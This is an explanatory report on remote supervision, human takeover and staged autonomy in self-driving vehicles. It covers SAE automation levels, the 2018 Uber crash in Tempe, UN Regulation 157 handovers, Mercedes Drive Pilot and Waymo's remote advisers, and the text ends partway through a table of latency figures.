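# Remote supervision and human takeover in the deployment of self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots

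## What remote supervision, takeover and staged autonomy are

Remote supervision means that people at a distance watch over self-driving vehicles or robots and help when a machine reaches its limits. A takeover happens when a person takes control from the machine, on request or on their own judgment. Companies that run robotaxis, self-driving lorries, delivery robots and, more recently, humanoid robots rely on one or both because their machines can do most of a job but not all of it. They usually combine this with staged autonomy, which means deploying the machine in steps, each allowing it more places, tasks or hours with less human oversight.

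Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, call remote operation a bridging technology. It lets a company run a service with nobody at the wheel, even though researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can. The transition to full autonomy has been slow. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that early predictions of widespread automated driving did not come true, and that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems only in June 2026, a decade after those predictions.

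### Who must act when the system fails

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a voluntary standard that the engineering body SAE International develops jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in who must act when the system fails.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its definitions on the "dynamic driving task". This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

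- **Level 2: the driver, at once.** The system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches the road the whole time and must step in with or without a warning.
- **Level 3: the driver, after a request.** An automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, drives the car, and the person in the seat may do other things. When the system nears its limits it issues a request and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" while the person takes over. The person must also react without any request to a failure nobody could miss, such as a burst tyre.
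- **Level 4: the system.** It has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop with no human help. Anyone aboard is a passenger.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the difference between Levels 3 and 4 in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where the road has a shoulder. It is still Level 3 because it may need the driver if it fails where there is no shoulder, such as on a bridge.

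The manufacturer assigns the automation level according to what it designed the system to do, and no outside test can establish it. A prototype Level 4 system counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to brake. The level is therefore a poor guide to how well the car drives today. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a harder driving task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades.

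### Five forms of human cover

The people who back up these machines differ mainly in how fast they have to act.

A **safety driver** sits in the vehicle, watches how it drives, and can brake or steer immediately. The driver gets no warning before the vehicle makes a mistake and, depending on the hazard, may have only a fraction of a second to react.

At Level 3, a **driver who takes over on request** has those several seconds to do so. Wendling pointed out that a handover in the middle of an emergency makes no sense, so the car has to handle anything urgent itself and hand over afterwards. Germany had already written this principle into law by 2021.

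A **remote driver** steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from another location, using camera images and a wireless link. SAE International defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT and/or DDT fallback" by such a person. DDT is the dynamic driving task, and fallback is the response when the automated system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. While driving, a remote driver needs to react as quickly as someone at the wheel, despite the delay the link adds. A remote driver may have more time than a safety driver to take over, because the job often starts with a request or when the car has already stopped. In robotics, this kind of remote control is called teleoperation.

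A **remote adviser** provides remote assistance, which SAE defines as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human" of "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle, so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated driving system performs the whole driving task throughout, so an adviser can take seconds or even minutes to respond, as long as the vehicle is safe in the meantime. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

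A **field crew** travels to the vehicle to drive it away, repair it or get it towed. J3016 has no separate term for this crew. Its closest term is "fleet operations", which includes dealing with breakdowns and emergencies.

According to Wendling, distinguishing driving from assistance was one of the hardest problems her committee faced. Shi and colleagues draw the line by where the remote person's input enters the vehicle's system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then controls the steering and brakes. Input at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The remote person's equipment doesn't determine which it is. For example, someone might turn a steering wheel to show that a dark patch on the road is only a shadow, and the car could treat that movement as information and still do its own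 steering.

By contrast, the British standards body BSI (2023) counts even monitoring the road from afar as remote driving if it is done "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under that definition, an office employee whose job is to press a stop button in time would be a remote driver, even if they never steered. The British definition seems more useful for judging safety because it depends on how quickly the person must react.

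### A lorry in the lane

Wendling gave the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking a driverless car's lane, so the car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The vehicle could be a lorry unloading.

- The safety driver lets the system try, and brakes or steers if the car starts to pull out in front of somebody.
- The driver on request has perhaps been reading. An alert sounds, and within a few seconds this person has to look up, understand the scene and drive round the lorry.
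- The remote driver sees the lorry through the car's cameras and steers past it with a joystick or wheel. A vehicle that depends on this is Level 3, since a human performs the fallback.
- The remote adviser looks at the same images, recognises that the lorry will not move soon, and sends an instruction to pass it. The car picks the moment and does the driving. This vehicle is Level 4.
- The field crew sets out only if the car stays stuck, for instance because it has broken down behind the lorry.

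Remote advice can also be dangerous, because an adviser may direct the car somewhere its software would not have gone alone, for example by telling it that an area where it detected an object is drivable. Shi and colleagues warn that the car may then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the adviser has to keep watching until it has passed through the area. During this period, the adviser has much less time to react than one would expect in an advisory role.

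Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that remote advice is often less useful than remote driving. They say a car must stop before an adviser can help, which holds up the traffic behind it, while a remote driver can take over a moving car and drive it for a longer stretch. However, J3016 does not require a car to stop before it receives advice. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving. Hans and Walter acknowledge that the main drawback of remote driving is that it needs a faster and steadier connection.

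### Limits, stops and numbers

**Operating conditions**, which the industry calls the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds, sites or tasks for which a company designs a system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A level means little unless these limits are stated too, as the airport shuttle shows.

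The **minimal risk condition** is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or just halt in its lane. J3016 distinguishes this from the cruder "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle stops wherever it is because the driving system has failed or a Level 3 driver has ignored a request to take over. The two can look identical from outside. A minimal risk condition may still be dangerous, since it is only the least risky option available, as later cases from San Francisco illustrate.

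**Latency** is the delay in sending images to a remote person or commands back. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in that time. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, and companies report quite different figures. Latency is only part of the wait, because someone must also accept the request and make sense of an unfamiliar street before sending a command.

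The **supervision ratio** is the number of machines per remote staff member on duty. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote staff on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly 43 vehicles per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the company's emergency response team in the 70, so the number of vehicles per adviser is probably somewhat higher.

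Whether 43 cars is a lot for one person depends on the **intervention rate**, which is how often a person steps in, per mile, hour or task. As an invented example, if each car needed one minute of help per hour, one person would have 43 minutes of work an hour and could mostly keep up. At two minutes per car, that person would have 86 minutes of work an hour and the queue would never clear. The average also doesn't show the worst case, when many cars need help at once.

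Actual intervention rates are hard to find. Markey's office asked seven US companies for theirs, and all seven declined. One of them, May Mobility, argued in a letter published alongside Aurora's that the figures follow no common standard and could mislead. That argument serves the company's interests, but it is reasonable, since a car on quiet suburban roads will need less help than a better car downtown. The safety researcher Philip Koopman adds, in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent requests are a problem of cost more than of safety. He worries about the car that fails to request help because its software has misread the scene without detecting the error. A falling intervention rate is therefore good news only if someone has ruled out such missed requests.

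### Staged autonomy

No standard fixes the sequence of stages, and J3016 expressly denies that its levels are an order of deployment. A typical programme for a robotaxi might run like this:

1. The car drives a few mapped streets with a safety driver aboard.
2. The safety driver leaves, and the car drives the same streets with remote staff and a field crew behind it.
3. The company adds districts, night hours, rain or faster roads.
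4. Each remote person covers more cars.

Before a company reduces human supervision, it should have evidence that the machine can do without it. This evidence is hard to get because a safety driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the system. The company then has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Evidence also becomes less useful when conditions change, since a good record on dry streets by day shows little about performance on wet streets at night. If a step changes both the supervision and the operating conditions, it is difficult to know which caused any new problems.

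Such evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with supporting data that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UN rules of June 2026 use this approach. As Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also run a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

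Companies have good reasons to deploy in stages instead of waiting for a finished machine. A car that can handle nearly everything on its route can earn income from passengers now, if a person is available for the rest. Deployment also provides data on situations the software can't handle, which are rare and hard to invent in advance. Each one that reaches a remote adviser becomes a recorded example, and Aurora reviews its remote sessions to improve its product. Hans and Walter expect systems to depend on remote support most heavily early on and to need less as they learn to handle more situations. Staging also limits the harm an unproven system can do, since a flaw shows up in a few slow, supervised cars before it can reach a large fleet.

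Once the service is running, however, the company saves a wage for each person it removes, which gives it a reason to decide early that the evidence is sufficient. A larger service area does not prove that the technology has improved. J3016 notes in a footnote that operating limits may reflect revenue potential and risk management as well as technical ability.

### Two questions for every case

Does the person have time to act? And is the machine safe while it waits?

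The first question matters most for a safety driver, because a car in traffic keeps moving, while the second matters more for a remote adviser. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles go to a minimal risk condition when the connection fails or becomes too slow. The office replied that this assumes the car can reach that condition without the advice it has lost. A walking robot may fall over when its motors stop, so even standing still requires active control.

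Remote driving can leave a car with neither a human nor an automated system able to drive it safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches roadworks its software cannot handle. A remote driver guides it in, but the connection degrades halfway through. The driver can no longer steer properly, and the automated system can't be relied on either because it is outside its operating conditions. The car might hit a worker, or brake hard and be hit from behind. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a car losing its connection on an urban road with another vehicle following, and concluded that braking in a straight line can be unsafe.

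They propose to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop, using a system built solely for that purpose. So far they have worked through an example but have not tested the approach on the road. It would let the safety argument rest on equipment the manufacturer can test instead of on the mobile network, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee.

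## A driver ready to take over: Uber's 2018 test car and Mercedes Drive Pilot

Having a safety driver in the car did not prevent a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. A safety driver seems like the most dependable form of human backup because they can brake directly, with no wireless delay. Newsday (2023) describes the Tempe crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system.

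The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor logs and video of the driver.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
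| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the label to vehicle, still stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Keeps the vehicle label and predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
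| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle, stationary, then predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the label to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the label to bicycle, directly ahead; it is too late to steer round, and the system holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
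| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software predicted an object's movement partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. It also assumed that unknown objects stood still. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the software relabelled her, it treated her as a new object with no history. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained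 them for it.

Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, the system waited. During that second, it could check the hazard or work out another path, or the safety driver could take over. The system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to make the impact less severe. Vasquez therefore got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before impact, when she had already looked up.

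The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's design switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulations assumed perfectly working sensors. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

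The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have stopped. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a bend, and even a careful driver might not have been looking in her direction. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from her. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

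### From two people to one

Vasquez had begun her training as the second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber put one employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and another in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

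This was a badly prepared step in staged autonomy. The tablet made recording easier, but the lone driver now had to look away from the road to use it. There was also no colleague to notice a hazard or object if the driver used a phone. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing its drivers.

Those recordings would have shown how often Vasquez looked away from the road. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, during her first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

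Accounts conflict on what Vasquez was looking at instead of the road. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. According to Newsday, her lawyers later said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee.

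The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

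Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer replied that a crash had been bound to happen eventually without a second employee in the car.

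*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classes the car as Level 3, which is misleading because Uber required its drivers to watch constantly and keep their hands hovering over the wheel. The NTSB treated the system as intended for Level 4. Still, the question is fair, and it applies to drivers who follow the rules as well as those who don't.

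### Why watching is hard

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators missed faint signals late in their shifts. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

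Complacency is a related problem. People who trust a machine check it less often, particularly when they have something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch the system's mistakes, and they caught about 82% when its reliability varied during the session but only about 33% when it stayed constant.

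The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worked out the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate, which often includes the hardest parts. The operator also has to monitor a machine for long periods when little happens, and even a motivated person can't do that well for more than about half an hour. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice. Someone who hasn't been controlling a process also needs time to work out what is going on before they can act sensibly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human action, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

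A safety driver faces nearly all of this. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and a safety driver covers 100 miles a shift. The driver will see one such mistake every 100 shifts on average. If engineers make these mistakes ten times rarer, the driver will see one every 1,000 shifts, which is several years of work. The car is safer, but the person watching it gets even less practice and has even more reason to relax. The NTSB likewise concluded from the research it reviewed that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

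Streaming television was misconduct, and the NTSB called Vasquez's long glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, but misconduct is only part of the explanation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, even though it checked recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Better hiring won't prevent this kind of distraction if good employees also drift into it.

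Keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. At the end, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, and the automated car did not respond. Twenty-one people crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. This is the most worrying of these results for anyone who relies on driver-monitoring cameras, because a camera would have classed many of these people as attentive. Like the earlier experiments, the study is now dated, and it tested ordinary drivers without a safety driver's training. Cars have since become more reliable, which should make this kind of misplaced trust more likely.

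Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car and installed a camera that alerted both driver and supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, newer software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

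Tesla's safety monitors have much the same watching job, some of them from the passenger seat.

### What the test miles can show

Defenders of safety drivers can reply that the arrangement has mostly worked. Companies have driven many millions of test miles with someone at the wheel, and deaths like Herzberg's in Tempe have been rare.

Waymo published one of the more detailed records in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a trained person at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues counted 18 collisions and other contacts that happened, and 29 more in simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over. They judged none of the 47 likely to cause severe injury. On those figures, safety drivers prevented more contacts than occurred, which is good evidence that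 they can be useful in a well-run programme.

It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because deaths are rare per mile even with ordinary drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by *n*. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Having no deaths in 6.1 million miles proves little, because fewer than 0.1 would be expected at the human rate.

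Uber's record before the crash would have looked reassuring too. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in automated mode from September 2016 to March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. These figures would not have revealed a driver who spent a third of the trip looking down.

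A clean record reflects the car, the driver, the route and the company's supervision together. It can support continuing the same arrangement, but it can't show that the software would be safe on its own or that one person can supervise the car as well as two. Another company with weaker supervision shouldn't use it as evidence for the safety of its own cars. Direct measures of attention would be more informative, such as how often drivers look away and how quickly they react to a fault the company introduces on a closed course.

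### Ten seconds' notice

At Level 3, the driver does not have to watch the road constantly but must take over on request. The United Nations (2020) adopted rules for such systems on motorways in June 2020, and they took effect the following January. They cover "automated lane keeping systems", which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), as amended, allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation sets out the handover as follows.

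1. **Switching on.** The driver has to activate the system deliberately, belted in and available to take over. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions.
2. **Checking the driver.** The car looks for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. At least two separate signs must have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If not, the car gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
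3. **Requesting a takeover.** The regulation calls this a "transition demand". For something known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it if nobody responds. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it has to come as soon as the system detects the problem. The driver gets a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's built-in display stops.
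4. **Escalating.** The car keeps driving. Within four seconds it must step up the warning and include a physical signal, such as vibration.
5. **Handing over.** The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Simply taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or mirrors.
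6. **Stopping.** If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may start this immediately after a severe fault.

The car remains responsible for emergencies throughout. If a collision is imminent, it must brake, with full force if necessary, even when braking can only soften the impact. In Tempe, Uber's system instead held back and left the emergency to the driver. The regulation is consistent with Barbara Wendling's objection to handovers during an emergency.

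If the driver doesn't answer a takeover request, the car waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. At 60 km/h it covers about 167 metres in that time and needs another 35 to stop at the normal braking limit. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres and needs another 163, more than half a kilometre in total. This is manageable for a motorway exit that the car knows about from its map. A fallen load may be much closer, so the driver may not have ten seconds to respond, and the car must be able to brake or steer clear without help.

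Where the car stops also matters. A car that can change lanes by itself may reach the hard shoulder, but one that can't will stop in its own lane, with traffic coming up behind.

The regulation may soon matter less to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the UN's newer rules for automated driving.

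### How long drivers take

Most people can take over driving within ten seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator, with no emergencies. Drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control when they had nothing else to do, and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times varied far more, from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds without reading and from about 3 to 21 seconds with it.

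Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a device. Takeover times also varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that slow a typical driver are likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

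These experiments are also dated, and most took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that something is likely to happen. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour in their own car might need longer to take control. On the other hand, the insistent alarms that the UN rules require would probably have made Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers take over sooner.

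Safety depends much more on those slow drivers than on the mean. If a fleet has 10,000 handovers a day and 1% of drivers don't respond within ten seconds, 100 cars a day would begin to stop on motorways, even if the other 99% of drivers respond within five seconds. Halving the typical driver's response time from four seconds to two wouldn't change that number. Checking that the driver is awake before any request comes could reduce it considerably, so the 30-second availability check is one of the most valuable parts of the regulation.

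A driver who takes the controls within a ten-second deadline can still drive poorly for the next half minute. Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. That delay is acceptable on a clear, straight road, but much less so if the reason for the handover is roadworks just ahead.

### Drive Pilot on sale, and withdrawn

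Mercedes-Benz put this kind of handover into cars that people could buy. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported that German regulators had approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot system under the UN requirements for speeds up to 60 km/h, and that more than 13,100 kilometres of motorway were suitable for it. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit that made Mercedes the first company authorised to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state (California DMV, 2023). The permit covered certain highways during the day, at up to 40 mph.

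The early version of Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic, and the update let it work in flowing traffic too, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced German permission for 95 km/h in December 2024. Drive Pilot was then an option on two luxury saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS, from 5,950 euros. The US version stayed at 60 km/h, Carscoops reported after the company clarified the point.

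These narrow conditions made the handover safer, because a car moving at traffic-jam speed needs only a short distance to stop in its lane and surprises the drivers behind it less. The conditions also meant that owners could rarely use the system they had paid for.

Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and supplier changes. None of these is a safety failure, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether drivers were taking over in time. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, the revised S-Class went on sale without Level 3 in Germany as well. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a future Level 3 system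 for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the top of the UN range.

The driving systems Mercedes presented in November 2026 were Level 2. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes one that follows a route from address to address, with early access for selected California owners from December. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Erster Hersteller in Deutschland* (2026) reported that hands-free motorway driving would launch in Germany before the end of the year. In the United States, hands-free motorway driving will arrive in spring 2027 and work at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

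These systems work on far more roads than Drive Pilot did and are probably a better product for most buyers. But the driver must once again watch constantly, at more than twice the speed at which Drive Pilot let American drivers look away.

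## Waymo: remote staff who advise but do not drive

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote staff don't watch each car. Nobody has to stare for hours at a car that almost never fails, which was the problem Uber's safety driver had. Remote staff answer a car's request for help, then move on to the next request. They rarely need to react within a second, but they must answer correctly about a street they have only just seen.

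### From question to decision

Waymo explained the process to Senator Markey in February 2026, in a letter that his office released alongside Aurora's. A request goes through these steps:

1. **The car sends a request.** It does this in an ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if the software could confidently go ahead alone.
2. **The system finds an agent.** The request goes to someone who is free and has Waymo's certification for that type of task. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean. Suggesting a path round an obstacle is harder.
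3. **The car carries on.** The automated driving system stays in charge while the request is open. Most of the time it resolves the question before the agent has replied.
4. **The agent answers.** On average this takes "a matter of seconds" from the request, including transmission both ways and the time the agent spends looking at the scene.
5. **The car decides.** It can use the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. The agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

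In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would shortly be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Other companies divide the work in a similar way. May Mobility's cars propose a manoeuvre, and the agent approves it or suggests another. Motional's cars stop and send a description of the situation with a proposed plan. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its cars' requests involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6% do now, because the cars have become better at changing lanes to get past. Steering round an object is apparently easier to automate than some of the judgements the cars still need help with.

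Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort.

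### Seventy people

About half of Waymo's 70 or so agents on duty work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet of about 3,000 cars made more than 400,000 paid trips a week in February. If 70 agents are on duty day and night, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or a little under two minutes per trip. That includes time spent waiting for requests, so the average passenger gets very little human attention. With about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, much of the fleet must be able to manage alone at any moment. A surge of requests can overwhelm a staff of this size, as happened during the San Francisco blackout of 2025.

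Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, good English and a clean driving record, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test. Waymo retrains all agents every six months and bans personal devices from the operations floor. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs further training before returning to live work.

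In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spending several days at one of the sites. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices match an industry guideline and count as remote assistance rather than remote driving. An audit like this can establish that staff follow procedures, but it is weaker evidence that their answers are right.

Waymo gives the most complex and urgent tasks to its Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

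A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows what remote staff can do after a collision. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles outside a school, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it struck her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries. No remote adviser could have helped before the impact, and Waymo relies on its software for all braking and swerving to avoid a crash.

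### What seven companies disclosed

Markey put the same 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, the seven companies that withheld their intervention rates.

Waymo argued that people would learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, because the software resolves most of them before an agent responds. It also said that requests per mile had fallen considerably, but gave no numbers. Its first point is fair, since frequent requests don't make a car unsafe. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a human changed the plan, which would exclude the requests that Waymo considers misleading. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

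The companies were somewhat more open about latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures:

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to overseas staff (medians) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not given |
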